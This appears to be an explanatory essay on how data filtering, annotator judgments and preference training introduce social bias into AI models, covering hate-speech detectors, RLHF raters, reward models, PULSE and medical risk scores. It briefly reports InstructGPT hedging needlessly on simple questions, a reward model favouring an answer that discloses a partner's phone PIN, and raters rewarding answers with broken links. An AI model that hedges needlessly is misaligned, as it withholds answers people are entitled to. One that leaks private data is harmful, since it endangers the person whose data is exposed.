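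Filtering tends to produce better models. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz, who are critical of quality filters, call that contribution undeniable. But for *FineVision* (2025), a collection of images with text, removing examples with low quality scores generally brought no improvement, so the curators didn't filter by those scores. Filters against abusive language make a model less likely to produce such language, but can lower its scores on other tests.

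Some of what C4's blocklist removed was bad for Black people in particular. The native speakers who worked with Deas and colleagues found more offensive and stereotyped text in the version without the blocklist. Even with the blocklist, they considered 24.5% of the dialect texts stereotyped, though they rarely agreed on which ones. They also thought about half of the texts were unlikely to have been written by native speakers. Some were advertisements in which companies imitated the dialect, including one with the line "ball out by clicking the link below". Adding more text like this would raise the dialect's share of the data without representing its speakers any better.

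There is a trade-off between removing abuse and keeping what groups write themselves, and current filters do both badly. Stranisci and colleagues asked two linguistics students to read 500 sentences and consider the harm of both removing and keeping each one. The students would have kept 88.5% of what the filters flagged. That is a very small panel, and the sample deliberately included many sentences on which the automated systems disagreed. All four filters also missed 2,948 sentences that a newer safety model classed as toxic or demeaning. Hong and colleagues estimate that about 33 million image-caption pairs from pornographic and other explicit sites would pass both of DataComp's filters.

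Dodge and colleagues recommend against using blocklists, because whether a word is offensive depends on who uses it and why. A model that reads the whole sentence could take that into account. But most of the 16 filters that Deas and colleagues tested were models, and most of them still disadvantaged the dialect, so replacing blocklists with models is not enough to remove the bias.

### From the filter to the finished model

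The best way to find out whether a skewed filter produces a skewed model is to train the same model with and without the filter and compare the results for different groups. Researchers have done this for images and found that filtering with CLIP improved results on Western tests but worsened them on the Dollar Street photos. *FineVision* cites similar research from 2024, in which keeping only English captions raised a model's scores on Western tests but made it worse at understanding other cultures and worse for poorer groups.

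The evidence for text is much weaker. Dodge and colleagues tested a model built on T5 with 294,000 questions that made it choose between people of two ethnicities, for example by saying which of two women was a bad driver. It tended to link "Jewish" with good things and "Arab" with bad ones. In C4, 73.2% of the emotionally loaded words near "Jewish" were positive, compared with 65.7% near "Arab". The model's bias matches the text, but the researchers say they have not shown that the text caused it. The result also concerns what C4 contains rather than what its filters removed. However, the researchers published versions of C4 with and without the blocklist filter applied, so others could train a model on each version and compare them.

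Gururangan and colleagues likewise left the effect on finished models to later research. They mention that chatbots do worse with minority dialects of English. Filtering out those dialects would have this effect, but so would a shortage of such text on the web.

*Adapting English Quality Classifiers for Multilingual LLM Pretraining Data Selection* (2026) comes closer, because its researchers did train models on the filtered text. In two tests, they found no sign that extending an English quality filter to other languages introduced a bias. However, they compared their filter with another quality filter, so the tests would not have revealed a bias that both share.

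A skew in the finished model can also come from later training. *The Culture Funnel* (2026) reports that text about particular cultures makes up a smaller share of the data at each later stage than in the original web text. In *The Alignment Veto* (2025), researchers looked inside models for knowledge of values in the Middle East and North Africa. The models had learned it in their first training and kept it through the next stage, but stopped expressing it after training on people's preferences between answers, so changing the web filter would not have helped.

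## People who label posts and rate chatbot answers

Abuse filters usually learn from posts that people have labelled, and chatbots learn from people's ratings of their answers. Both labels and ratings are partly matters of opinion, so what a system learns depends on who gives them, what instructions those people get and what happens when they disagree.

### African American English in hate-speech data

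*The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (Sap, Card and colleagues, 2019) examined two collections of tweets that researchers often use to train hate-speech detectors. The smaller collection has 24,783 tweets, gathered using 1,000 terms from an online database of hate speech. At least three people judged each tweet, and 77% of the tweets were labeled "offensive". The larger collection has almost 100,000 tweets, and five people judged each one.

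To estimate dialect, the researchers used a program that another team had trained on 60 million tweets and American census data. In both collections, tweets that looked more like African American English were more likely to have the label "offensive" or "abusive". The correlations were 0.42 and 0.36, where 0 means no connection and 1 a perfect one.

The researchers then trained a detector on each collection. The first flagged 46.3% of the African American English tweets that annotators had not found offensive, compared with 9.0% of such tweets in the English associated with White Americans. The second flagged 26.0% and 4.5%, respectively. The first detector also missed 7.9% of the White-associated English tweets that annotators had found offensive or hateful, compared with 1.1% of those in African American English.

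The first detector flagged 46.3% of the African American English tweets that annotators had not labelled offensive. A developer who checked only accuracy would still have thought it worked better on African American English, where it was right 94.3% of the time, than on White-associated English, where it was right 87.5% of the time. With so many false positives, its accuracy could be that high only if annotators had labelled at least 88% of the African American English test tweets offensive. When nearly all the tweets in a dialect are labelled offensive, a detector can flag nearly all of them and still be right most of the time.

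These results don't depend entirely on the program that guessed the dialect. On another set of tweets, from users who had stated their race, the first detector was about 1.5 times as likely to label tweets by African Americans offensive. Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber (2019), in *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets*, trained detectors on five collections of tweets and found the same kind of bias in all five.

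The annotators may not be the only cause. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) describes earlier research in which identity terms became false signs of toxicity because they appeared too often in the abusive examples. Dark skin became a sign of pornography at Clarifai in the same way, though no one had mislabelled a photo. A dataset collected from a list of hateful terms could easily have this problem with dialect, because some of those terms are harmless among the people who use them.

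### Telling annotators the likely dialect

To find out how much the annotators contributed, Sap and colleagues had different groups of online workers judge the same 1,351 tweets. One group saw only the text, another also saw the likely dialect, and a third got instructions to consider each tweet author's likely race. The table shows how often each group answered "yes" for tweets in African American English.

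| What annotators knew | Could offend someone | Offends me |
|---|---|---|
| Only the text | 42.5% | 26.9% |
| Likely dialect | 33.1% | 23.2% |
| Likely race of the author | 30.1% | 18.0% |

The drop from 26.9% to 23.2% could be due to chance, but the other three drops were statistically significant. Since the tweets were identical, the differences must come from how people judged them. Knowing the dialect presumably helped some annotators recognise ordinary expressions. In African American English, for example, "his ass" can simply mean "him". When the researchers tested Perspective, a detector from Google's parent company Alphabet, it gave "I saw his ass yesterday" a toxicity score of 95% and "I saw him yesterday" a score of 6%.

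The lower figures are not necessarily correct, though. About 75% of the workers were White, and some may have softened their answers to avoid seeming prejudiced. *Handling Bias in Toxic Speech Detection* (2022), a survey of the field, also warns that telling annotators an author's race or dialect can encourage their prejudices instead of suppressing them.

### What the annotators believe

In a follow-up, *Annotators with Attitudes* (2021), Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues asked 641 Americans to rate 15 posts and then answer questions about their beliefs. Five posts were hostile to Black people, five were in African American English and five contained swearing. One questionnaire measured racist beliefs, such as the belief that racial inequality doesn't exist.

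Annotators with more racist beliefs rated the anti-Black posts as much less racist. The correlation was −0.57, so questionnaire scores accounted for about a third of the variation between annotators. These annotators also rated the posts in African American English as more racist, but that correlation was only 0.09, which accounts for less than 1% of the variation. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* reports both results in one sentence without the numbers, which makes them sound equally strong.

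In a second study, 173 people rated 571 posts, some of which combined African American English with swearing. Conservative annotators found the posts in African American English more offensive and more racist than liberal annotators did. But Black and White annotators did not differ in how they rated the dialect in either study. The researchers had expected a difference, and they suggest they found none because opinions of the dialect vary among Black people and many people who aren't Black now use it online.

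The researchers also compared Perspective's scores with their annotators' ratings. For anti-Black posts, the scores correlated somewhat more strongly with the ratings of people with more racist beliefs (0.29) than with those of people with fewer (0.17). The difference narrowly missed statistical significance, and the researchers call this part of the study a pilot.

### How a majority vote hides disagreement

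Developers usually need one label per post, so they often take the majority's answer or an average. Suppose one person in five finds a certain post harmless, and a panel of five people, chosen at random, votes on it. The panel calls the post harmless if at least three of them do. If h is the share of people who find it harmless, the chance of that is:

10h³(1 − h)² + 5h⁴(1 − h) + h⁵

The three terms are the chances of exactly three, four and five "harmless" votes. With h at 0.2, they add up to 5.8%. Across 1,000 such posts, the panels would produce about 58 "harmless" labels, although 20% of the individual votes were "harmless", and the detector would be trained on those labels with no record of the disagreement.

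| Share who find the post harmless | Panel of 3 says "harmless" | Panel of 5 | Panel of 11 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 10% | 6% | 1% |
| 40% | 35% | 32% | 25% |

Larger panels protect well against careless clicking, but they make a minority opinion even less likely to win. If only one person in five recognises a phrase as a slur, perhaps because the other four have never been its target, a panel of five that decides by majority vote will miss it 94% of the time.

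### How ratings train a chatbot

A language model trained only to continue text is not yet a good assistant. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI turned GPT-3 into InstructGPT, the direct predecessor of ChatGPT, with the help of about 40 contractors.

First, the contractors wrote good answers to about 13,000 prompts, and the model learned to imitate those answers. Next, they ranked several of the model's own answers to each of about 33,000 prompts. Ranking four answers gives six pairwise comparisons, and ranking nine gives 36. Records of which answers people liked better are called preference data. OpenAI used this data to train a reward model, a second model that scores each answer by predicting how much the raters would like it.

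In the last step, the chatbot answered prompts from a third set, the reward model scored the answers, and a program adjusted the chatbot to score higher. No person had to read these answers. If the reward model had learned a prejudice from the raters, this step would train the chatbot to give answers that fit that prejudice.

The scores have a precise meaning. If answer A gets the score a and answer B gets the score b, the predicted chance that a rater prefers A is:

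1 / (1 + e^−(a − b))

The chance that a rater will prefer the higher-scoring of two answers is predicted to be 73% if it leads by one point and 95% if it leads by three. If the scores are equal, each answer has a 50% chance of being preferred. Training adjusts the reward model until these predictions fit the raters' recorded choices as well as possible.

The ratings had a large effect, although the extra training took less than 2% of the computing power used for GPT-3. Contractors preferred InstructGPT's answers to GPT-3's 85% of the time, and they also preferred those of an InstructGPT version less than a hundredth of GPT-3's size. InstructGPT produced about 25% less toxic text than GPT-3 when asked to be respectful, but did not do significantly better on two tests of social bias.

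Training on ratings can strengthen a bias that the model already has. For *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), researchers at Anthropic measured how strongly models linked 76 occupations with men or women. Models trained on ratings had much the same associations as models without that training, but stronger ones. The researchers think this happens because the training makes a model's answers less varied, so whatever was already likely becomes more likely.

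The same process can turn a modest preference among raters into something a chatbot does almost every time. Suppose 60% of raters prefer a cautious answer to a blunt one. The reward model then scores the cautious answer about 0.4 points higher. A chatbot that imitated the raters would be blunt 40% of the time, but one that always picked the higher-scoring answer would never be blunt. Real training pushes chatbots in that direction, though it doesn't usually go that far.

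### Who the raters were

A few early papers included surveys of the raters. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) covers an earlier OpenAI project, and *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024), which examines whose culture and values the method reflects, repeats the figures for InstructGPT. *LaMDA* (2022), about a Google chatbot, states that the raters may not fully reflect the chatbot's users.

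| Raters | What the survey found |
|---|---|
| OpenAI, summaries (2020) | 45% American, 30% Filipino |
| OpenAI, InstructGPT (2022) | 22% Filipino, 22% Bangladeshi, 17% American |
| Google, LaMDA safety labels, US group (2022) | 41% White |
| Anthropic, 28 selected workers, US-based (2022) | 68% White, 4% Black |
| Anthropic, 115 other workers, US-based (2022) | 82% White, 9% Black |

These groups were small. Anthropic's selected group had 28 workers, so the 4% was one person, and none of the 28 was over 54. Early in the project, roughly 20 workers had supplied about 80% of the data. Anthropic chose which workers to keep mainly by how sophisticated and varied their conversations with the chatbot were.

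InstructGPT reflected the preferences of OpenAI's customers as well as those of its raters, because customers supplied most of the prompts. These customers had joined through a waiting list that began with OpenAI employees. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that they aligned the model with a specific group of people, not with "human values" in general.

Companies have since published much less. In *Decoding Alignment*, Chalkidis (2025) reviewed the documents for six model families from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Alibaba. Most of the information about raters came from the early papers. OpenAI gave no further details for GPT-4 or later models. For Llama 2, which used about 1.4 million comparisons, Meta described the tests that some annotators had to pass but didn't say how many annotators there were or who they were. Chalkidis found nothing about how Google chose raters for Gemma or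 how Alibaba chose them for Qwen.

### Reward models and African American English

In *Rejected Dialects*, Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025) tested 17 publicly available reward models on pairs of answers in which one was known to be better. They used a set of rules to translate 1,843 examples from mainstream English into African American English. If dialect made no difference, a reward model would pick the better answer equally often in both versions.

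All 17 reward models were less accurate on the translated version, by four percentage points on average and seven at most. The drop was statistically significant for 12 of them. When a user asked in mainstream English for a partner's iPhone PIN, one reward model correctly scored a refusal above an answer that supplied a PIN. When the question became "What my partner iPhone PIN?", it scored the answer with the PIN higher.

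The reward models also generally gave lower scores to answers translated into African American English. Even when the user's prompt was in that dialect, all 17 models scored replies in mainstream English higher, so a chatbot trained with them would learn to avoid the dialect.

However, the translations may be part of the problem. Speakers of the dialect judged that one set of the rules preserved meaning well, but they rated its results only about 3 out of 5 for naturalness. The reward models might have given lower scores to awkward English of any kind. When Mire and colleagues used 2,365 texts that people had written in African American English, with human translations into mainstream English, the pattern largely disappeared. Nine reward models gave the dialect higher scores, six gave it lower ones and two showed no clear difference. This test is also limited, because most of the texts were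 social media posts, while reward models learn to score answers to prompts. Scoring equally awkward mainstream English would help to show how much of the original pattern came from the dialect and how much from bad translation.

Mire and colleagues suggest that the lower accuracy comes partly from a shortage of African American English in preference data. This is plausible, because they found little of it in that data, and web filters often remove it from the text used for a model's initial training. But it isn't obvious that a chatbot should answer in the user's dialect. They cite a study in which speakers of African American English found a chatbot less trustworthy if it used the dialect than if it used standard English.

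### How written instructions steer raters

Employers tell raters what to look for. OpenAI's researchers wrote instructions for the contractors who rated InstructGPT's answers, and answered their questions about difficult cases in a shared chat room. The researchers had selected contractors partly for how often their judgments matched the researchers' own in a test. This probably made the data more consistent, but it also screened out people who disagreed with the researchers.

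OpenAI told its contractors to reward humility about what the model knows, and this seems to have made InstructGPT hedge too much. It sometimes said that a simple question had no single answer when it clearly had one. Ouyang and colleagues suspect that the instruction led contractors to reward hedging and that the reward model learned to do the same. They did not test this explanation by training another model with different instructions, and they say that the effect of instructions needs more study.

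Anthropic mostly let its workers decide for themselves what "helpful" and "harmful" meant, and it did not select them for agreement. Its researchers and workers preferred the same answer only about 63% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. The company did tell workers that they shouldn't reward made-up facts and that the chatbot should always be polite and friendly. Even so, workers often preferred answers containing web links that didn't work, apparently without checking them.

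Instructions also specify which goal comes first when two conflict. OpenAI told InstructGPT's raters to put helpfulness first when they labelled the training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation. Meta told the people writing example answers for Llama 2 to put harmlessness first when a prompt could lead to a problematic response. Chalkidis found that developers rarely explain such priorities in any detail, and that in every case the developers themselves appear to have chosen the goals on behalf of their companies.

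Pay can strengthen the influence of instructions on workers. *The Consensus Trap* (Munir, Mah and colleagues, 2026), a review of 346 papers on data annotation, describes workers who give the answer they think the client wants because honest disagreement could cost them money. High agreement in the data can therefore mean that workers have learned what the client expects.

### Whose values chatbots reflect

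Chalkidis argues that current chatbots have clear Western biases and that training them on preferences may flatten cultural differences. Munir and colleagues conclude that annotation projects often treat Western norms as universal. Their examples include the importance of honour in some societies, which annotators from other societies may overlook. Similar evidence comes from experiments on values in the Middle East and North Africa, in which models stopped expressing what they had learned once developers trained them on preferences.

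The raters' nationality can't fully explain their preference data. Among the InstructGPT contractors who answered the survey, more came from the Philippines or Bangladesh than from the United States. But they worked almost entirely in English, on prompts from OpenAI's customers and under instructions from its researchers. A rater in Bangladesh who follows those instructions well may produce much the same preference data as one in the United States.

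Preferences collected from one group may not suit another. Ouyang and colleagues found that contractors who had supplied no training data liked InstructGPT about as much as those who had, but both groups did the same job for the same company. Mire and colleagues point to newer efforts to collect preferences from a wider range of countries, such as the 2024 PRISM project, in which researchers question whether data from dominant groups works for everyone else.

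Some developers have tried to put their values in writing. Anthropic's first constitution for Claude, a list of principles used in training, drew on the UN's Universal Declaration of Human Rights and encouraged the model to consider non-Western perspectives. A written list is easier to criticise than the unstated preferences of 28 people. But a company still has to choose what goes on the list, and a model may not apply a principle the way its writers intended.

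### More varied raters

Hiring a wider range of people is the most obvious remedy, and it should help where groups judge differently. Munir and colleagues report that annotators are more likely to notice hate speech aimed at their own racial group. In the study of annotators' attitudes, Black annotators rated anti-Black posts slightly more offensive than White annotators did (3.85 versus 3.59 out of 5).

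But the same study found no such difference for posts in African American English, so adding Black annotators might not have changed those labels much. Annotators' beliefs mattered more, but few employers ask about them. Sap and colleagues recommend that dataset makers measure annotators' attitudes with a few short questions and publish the results. They also suggest including people who know the dialect, whatever their race.

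Recruiting a variety of raters achieves little if a majority vote then discards the minority's labels. If people who understand a phrase make up 20% of the pool from which a panel is drawn, the others will usually outvote them. A developer could instead send posts in a dialect to people who know it. If 80% of those people find a post harmless, a panel of five will label it harmless 94% of the time. For chatbots, Ouyang and colleagues raise the similar possibility of giving more weight to raters from a minority group when a text particularly affects that group. Someone would have to decide which texts those are and how much weight is fair.

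### Keeping the disagreement

Another remedy is to store every annotator's answer and train the model to predict how their answers would divide. A detector could then report that 20% of people would find a post harmless, or estimate how people with a particular background would judge it.

Finding out why raters disagree requires several people's judgments of each item. For InstructGPT, most comparisons were judged by only one contractor each, because more would have cost too much. The contractors agreed with each other about 73% of the time, but different patterns of disagreement could produce that rate. If each comparison had two possible answers, people might have split about 84 to 16 on every one, possibly because a consistent minority had preferences that the chatbot doesn't reflect. Or they might have all agreed on 46% of the comparisons and split evenly on the rest, possibly because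 many pairs of answers were equally good.

Raters also disagree because some of them make mistakes. A rater who prefers an answer with a broken link has probably made one, and a developer shouldn't preserve that preference as a point of view. Majority votes or expert checks make sense for questions of fact but are much harder to defend for questions such as whether a joke is offensive.

Even if a platform recorded disagreement perfectly, it would still have to either remove a post or leave it up. A chatbot company has more options, since it could offer versions that reflect different groups' preferences. Ouyang and colleagues suggest this, but they point out that such versions could still affect people outside the group that chose them. They consider it impossible to train one system that matches everyone's preferences at once.

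### Replacing raters with models

Many developers now use AI models to do some of the rating. A model can compare answers against written principles far faster than people can, and anyone can inspect those principles if the company publishes them. Using models also spares people from reading disturbing material all day. In 2024, Meta reported that most of the data for the later stages of Llama 3's training came from models.

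A model that acts as a judge has its own training data and can inherit biases from it. If the drop in accuracy that Mire and colleagues measured is real, replacing raters with similar models would make the labels worse for people who write in African American English. Munir and colleagues warn of a loop in which new models learn from data that older models approved, and unusual opinions gradually disappear. Using several models as judges would help only if their biases differed, but many models learned from similar text.

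People who check a model's labels don't reliably catch its errors. In *Bias in the Loop* (2025), Beck, Eckman and colleagues ran an experiment in which 2,784 people checked suggested readings of greenhouse gas figures from company reports. When participants had to correct the errors they flagged, they accepted more wrong suggestions, presumably because rejecting one meant extra work. Bonuses for good performance made no consistent difference. People who were sceptical of AI caught more errors than people who liked it, and attitude to AI predicted performance better than any demographic factor.

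Anyone could look up the right answers to those tasks in a table. A wrong label on a post written in a dialect is harder to spot, because a reviewer who doesn't know the dialect may see no reason to change it.

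## How much of the bias comes from the data

When a model trained on skewed data is itself skewed, the data may be only part of the cause, because people also chose the model's design, what it should predict and how to use it. Researchers can separate these causes only by changing one and keeping the others fixed. Several have done this with the data, and their results bear on a public argument between two well-known researchers in 2020.

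### The argument over PULSE

PULSE is a program that turns a blurry picture of a face into a sharp one. It searches the faces that an image generator called StyleGAN can produce for one that would match the blurry picture if shrunk to the same size. It can't recover the real face, because the blurry picture no longer contains the details. In June 2020, a Twitter user gave it a pixelated photo of Barack Obama, and it produced a picture of a white man.

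Yann LeCun, Facebook's chief AI scientist, said of a face generator trained on mostly white faces that "ML systems are biased when data is biased." He predicted that the same system trained on photos from Senegal would make everyone look African. Timnit Gebru, who co-led Google's ethical AI team and had co-written *Gender Shades*, replied, "You can't just reduce harms to dataset bias."

LeCun answered that he had never called data the only cause, according to an account of the exchange in The Gradient. He listed five causes: the data, the features a system measures, the model's architecture, its training objective and how people deploy it. But he thought data was now the main one. Engineers used to choose by hand which features of a picture a program should measure, and could introduce bias through those choices. Modern systems work out their own features from the raw pixels, and he saw no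 reason why choosing one common architecture over another would favour one type of person. He thought the most efficient remedy was to show the model each category equally often during training.

Gebru was talking about harm, which involves more than a wrong output. *Representing the Underrepresented* summarises her view that bias arises amid social disparities, and that removing it from AI requires addressing those disparities too. She and LeCun were therefore partly answering different questions. LeCun was explaining why one program produced white faces, and he could be right about that even if better data would not end other harms, such as the surveillance of minorities.

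Even for PULSE, the data explained only part of the bias. Its developers also blamed the unbalanced photos, and when they trained it on a more diverse set, its accuracy with respect to race ranged from 79 to 90%, according to *Image Resolution in Black and White*. But an article in the AI Incident Database describes how the artist Mario Klingemann got more non-white faces from the same Obama picture and the same generator by starting the search from different random points. So the generator could produce such faces, but PULSE's search had missed them, presumably because the mostly white photos made them harder to find.

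Another researcher, El Mahdi El Mhamdi, countered that the training objective also matters. Suppose a blurry patch of skin could belong to any of ten equally likely people, seven with a skin tone of 1 on a ten-point scale and three with a skin tone of 9. A model trained to minimise the average squared error will output the mean, 3.4, while one trained to minimise the average absolute error will output the median, 1. El Mhamdi expected the absolute error to produce more dark faces, and in this example it produces a lighter one, but he was right that the same data can give different results under different objectives.

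### The case against relying on data fixes

In *Moving Beyond “Algorithmic Bias is a Data Problem”* (2021), the computer scientist Sara Hooker accepts that data can be biased but argues that a model can amplify that bias rather than merely reflect it, and that some designs amplify it less than others. Part of her argument is that changing the mix of training examples, or their weights, is expensive and works only if developers know in advance which characteristic is causing the problem and have complete labels for it and all its proxies. A better model design might reduce the harm with less effort.

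Developers rarely meet those two conditions, according to *Bias in the Machine?* (2026). Amsterdam could reweight its welfare files by nationality because it had nationality on record. According to *On the relationship between research parasites and fairness in machine learning* (2021), a perfectly balanced dataset is often impossible to obtain because records of people reflect existing inequalities.

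Other researchers think the field already pays too much attention to models. Aleksander Madry of MIT told Communications of the ACM that people forget that "in some ways models are just a mirror of the data". In his example, tuberculosis scans often come from poorer countries with older machines, so a model can learn to recognise the machines instead of the disease. Any good learning system would find that pattern, so switching to another good model may not help.

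### Changing the share of women in chest X-rays

Equal numbers of men's and women's X-rays worked well in an experiment reported in *Gender imbalance in medical imaging datasets produces biased classifiers for computer-aided diagnosis* (Larrazabal, Nieto and colleagues, 2020). The researchers trained models to recognise 14 chest diseases and varied the share of women's X-rays in the training set from 0 to 100%, in steps of 25 points. Every training set had 48,568 images, and they made sure that men and women had the same number of cases of each disease. They ran the experiment 20 times with different selections of images.

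They scored each model by the chance that it would rank an X-ray showing a disease above one without it. Models trained on only one gender did worse on the other. Even when one gender supplied a quarter of the images, the average score for that gender was significantly lower than when it supplied half.

The balanced models did about as well on men as models trained only on men, although they were trained on half as many men. The same was true for women. In the invented example of two rules, helping the smaller group reduced accuracy for the larger one, but here there was no measurable loss. Men's and women's X-rays evidently have enough in common for a model to learn from both.

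Since only the gender mix differed between the training sets, the mix must have caused the gap. The pattern also held for three model architectures and in a second collection of X-rays, which supports LeCun's view that the choice of architecture matters less. However, women already supplied 43.5% of the images in the original collection, so the experiment shows a risk for datasets more lopsided than that one. Larrazabal and colleagues also point out that most public collections of medical images don't record patients' sex, which makes it impossible to balance them by sex.

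### Changing what a health model predicts

American hospitals use risk scores to decide which patients should get extra help, such as dedicated nurses and more appointments. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) examined a widely used commercial model at one large hospital. They had its scores, inputs and training objective, and the records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients.

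The model did not use race as an input. Its label was the patient's total medical cost in the following year, which it predicted about equally well for Black and White patients. Among the 5% of patients with the highest scores, those costs averaged $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for White patients.

But the hospital wanted to find sick patients, and Black patients cost an average of $1,801 less a year than White patients with the same number of chronic illnesses. The researchers mention several possible reasons, including poverty, mistrust, difficulty getting to a doctor and discrimination by doctors. Because of this gap, a Black patient had to be sicker than a White patient to get the same score. At the score where the hospital automatically selected patients for the programme, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic illnesses and White patients had 3.8.

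A simple count would have missed the bias. Black patients made up about 12% of the sample and 17.7% of those automatically selected, so the model might have seemed to favour them. The researchers simulated a selection that replaced healthier White patients with sicker Black ones until the two groups were equally ill at the cutoff, which raised the Black share of those selected to 46.5%.

They then trained three models of their own in the same way on the same patients, changing only the label. The table shows who was in the top 3% of scores and what share of all patients' costs and active chronic illnesses that group accounted for.

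| Label | Black patients in the top 3% | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic illnesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable cost (emergencies and hospital stays) | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
| Number of active chronic illnesses | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

Predicting illness instead of cost nearly doubled the share of Black patients. The hospital would have reached fewer of the most expensive patients but more of the sickest. (The share stayed well below 46.5% partly because the simulation used patients' actual illnesses, which no model can predict perfectly.)

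The model's manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic illnesses than White patients with the same scores. The manufacturer and the researchers then tried a label that combined health and cost, which reduced the excess by 84%, to 7,758.

Doctors reviewing the scores corrected very little of the bias. The group they enrolled was 19.2% Black, compared with 18.3% if they had picked patients at random from each band of scores. Picking the patients with the worst predicted health from each band would have raised the share to 26.9%.

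Both sides of the 2020 argument could cite this result in support. Obermeyer and colleagues say the fix required changing the data, specifically the labels, and not a new training technique. But choosing what a model should predict is also a design decision, and LeCun himself listed the objective separately from the data. The hospital's files already contained both costs and illnesses, so the bias came from choosing to predict costs instead of illness.

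### Why balanced data was not enough

Models can exaggerate a pattern in their training data, an effect researchers call bias amplification. In imSitu, a collection of pictures of people doing things, women appear cooking twice as often as men. Models trained on it predicted cooking three times as often for women as for men.

*Balanced Datasets Are Not Enough* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2018) tested whether balancing the pictures would cure the bias, using imSitu and the everyday photos in COCO. The researchers' models named the activity or the objects in a picture, not the person's gender. The researchers then trained a separate program to guess the gender from those answers alone. If a model lists handbags mainly for pictures of women, for example, the program can learn to guess "woman" whenever a handbag is listed. Random guessing would be right 50% of the time.

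The correct labels reveal gender too, since men and women appear with different objects. A fair comparison also has to allow for the model's mistakes. Wang and colleagues therefore added random errors to the correct labels until they were as inaccurate as the model's answers, and measured how well the program could guess gender from those. They defined amplification as:

amplification = correct guesses from the model's answers − correct guesses from equally inaccurate labels

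To balance the data, they removed pictures until each activity or object appeared about equally often with men and women.

| Training data | Correct labels | Labels with random errors | Model's answers | Amplification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COCO, original | 67.7% | 60.5% | 70.5% | 9.9 points |
| COCO, balanced | 53.2% | 52.9% | 63.2% | 10.4 points |
| imSitu, original | 68.3% | 56.5% | 76.9% | 20.5 points |
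| imSitu, balanced | 54.0% | 53.2% | 74.8% | 21.6 points |

After balancing, the correct labels revealed almost nothing about gender, but the models' answers still revealed it. Wang and colleagues suspect that the models were using unlabelled things in the pictures. For example, if children often appear in cooking scenes, a model may treat a child as a sign of cooking. Children appear more often with women in the rest of the pictures, so the model could then associate women with cooking, even when equal numbers of men and women cook.

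Suppose a dataset has 100 pictures each of men and women cooking, and 1,000 each of men and women doing something else. In the pictures without cooking, 300 of the women and 100 of the men are with a child. If the model recognises all the real cooking but mistakes a fifth of the non-cooking pictures with children for cooking, it will predict cooking for 160 women and 120 men, even though the cooking label was balanced between them.

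The amplification is probably smaller than the table's figures. The program guessed gender from the models' raw scores for each object or activity, but for the correct labels it had only yes-or-no answers. Raw scores contain more detail, which may explain some of the difference. Balancing also helped somewhat on COCO, where correct guesses from the model's scores fell from 70.5% to 63.2%. But it left only 6,156 of the 22,826 training pictures, and the model became much less accurate.

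Changing the training procedure worked better. Wang and colleagues added a critic, a second model that tried to guess gender from the main model's internal calculations, and trained the main model to make this:

penalty for wrong answers − λ × the critic's penalty

as small as possible. The critic's penalty grows when it guesses gender badly, so the main model benefits from hiding gender as well as from naming objects correctly. The number λ sets how much hiding gender counts. On the original data, this cut amplification from 9.9 to 4.6 points for COCO and from 20.5 to 6.6 for imSitu, with little loss of accuracy. Using the critic on balanced data brought it down further, to 2.5 and 4.6 points, but those models were less accurate because they had fewer pictures to learn from.

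These results support Hooker's claim that changing the model can take less work than changing the data. But training the critic required a label for the gender of the person in each training picture, so this remedy has one of the drawbacks she sees in data fixes. The link between children and women was already in the pictures, so the results don't show that the models created a bias from nothing.

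Olga Russakovsky, a computer scientist at Princeton, told Communications of the ACM that repeating examples from a small group is not very effective. She prefers adding artificial pictures that break an unwanted link, such as faces with only a hat or only sunglasses when the two usually appear together. Madry doubts that artificial data can fix bias in general, because making it requires already knowing how the world should look.

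### Labelling 200 million people in LAION-400M

Few researchers can compare a model with everything it learned from, because nobody has recorded who appears in a web-sized dataset. Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues (2025), in *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M*, tried to make such a record for 400 million captioned pictures from the web. They could still download about 376 million of them. A detection program found 277 million people in these pictures. The researchers discarded those too small to judge, which left 199.9 million people in 107.5 million pictures.

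The researchers needed software to label so many people. Three AI models classified gender in a sample of three million detections. The researchers then trained and tested a smaller model on 100,000 cases, most of which all three models had labelled the same way, and used it to label everyone. It classified 42% of the people as men and 35% as women, with the rest unclear or mixed.

They labelled race in a similar way, using seven categories. More than half of the people were labelled "unclear". About 28% were classified as White, roughly four times as many as were classified as Black, the next largest group.

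Girrbach and colleagues then searched for pictures whose captions contained any of 63 words related to crime. Men's share of these pictures was 57% higher than their share of the whole dataset. The share was 51% higher for people labelled Black, 206% higher for people labelled Middle Eastern, and 22% lower for both White and East Asian people. With a 206% increase, a group making up 2% of the dataset would make up about 6% of the pictures with crime words. The person described in such a caption could be a victim, a lawyer or a police officer as well as a criminal.

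The racial figures are only as good as the labels. Two people checked 648 of the pictures, and their agreement had a kappa of 0.654. Kappa measures how far agreement exceeds chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If the two people had used all eight answers (seven groups and "unclear") equally often, they would have agreed on 12.5% of the pictures by chance, and a kappa of 0.654 would mean that they agreed on about 70%. The software's agreement with people was almost as high, with a kappa of 0.638. It is therefore about as reliable as a second person's opinion of how somebody looks, but these figures don't show how the people in the pictures would describe themselves. Disagreement was high for the Middle Eastern group, which had the largest increase.

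Random errors in the labels would tend to hide a link with crime, but errors that depend on the setting could exaggerate it. To find examples of each group, Girrbach and colleagues searched for captions that mentioned related countries and terms. If many of the captions about Middle Eastern countries came from war reporting, the model could have learned to associate soldiers or ruined streets with the label "Middle Eastern", much as Clarifai's filter associated dark skin with pornography. It would then apply the label too often to the kind of picture whose caption mentions violence. Nobody has shown that this happened, but the researchers noticed that their gender model relied on clothing when a person was mostly hidden.

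### What "predicts 60 to 70%" means

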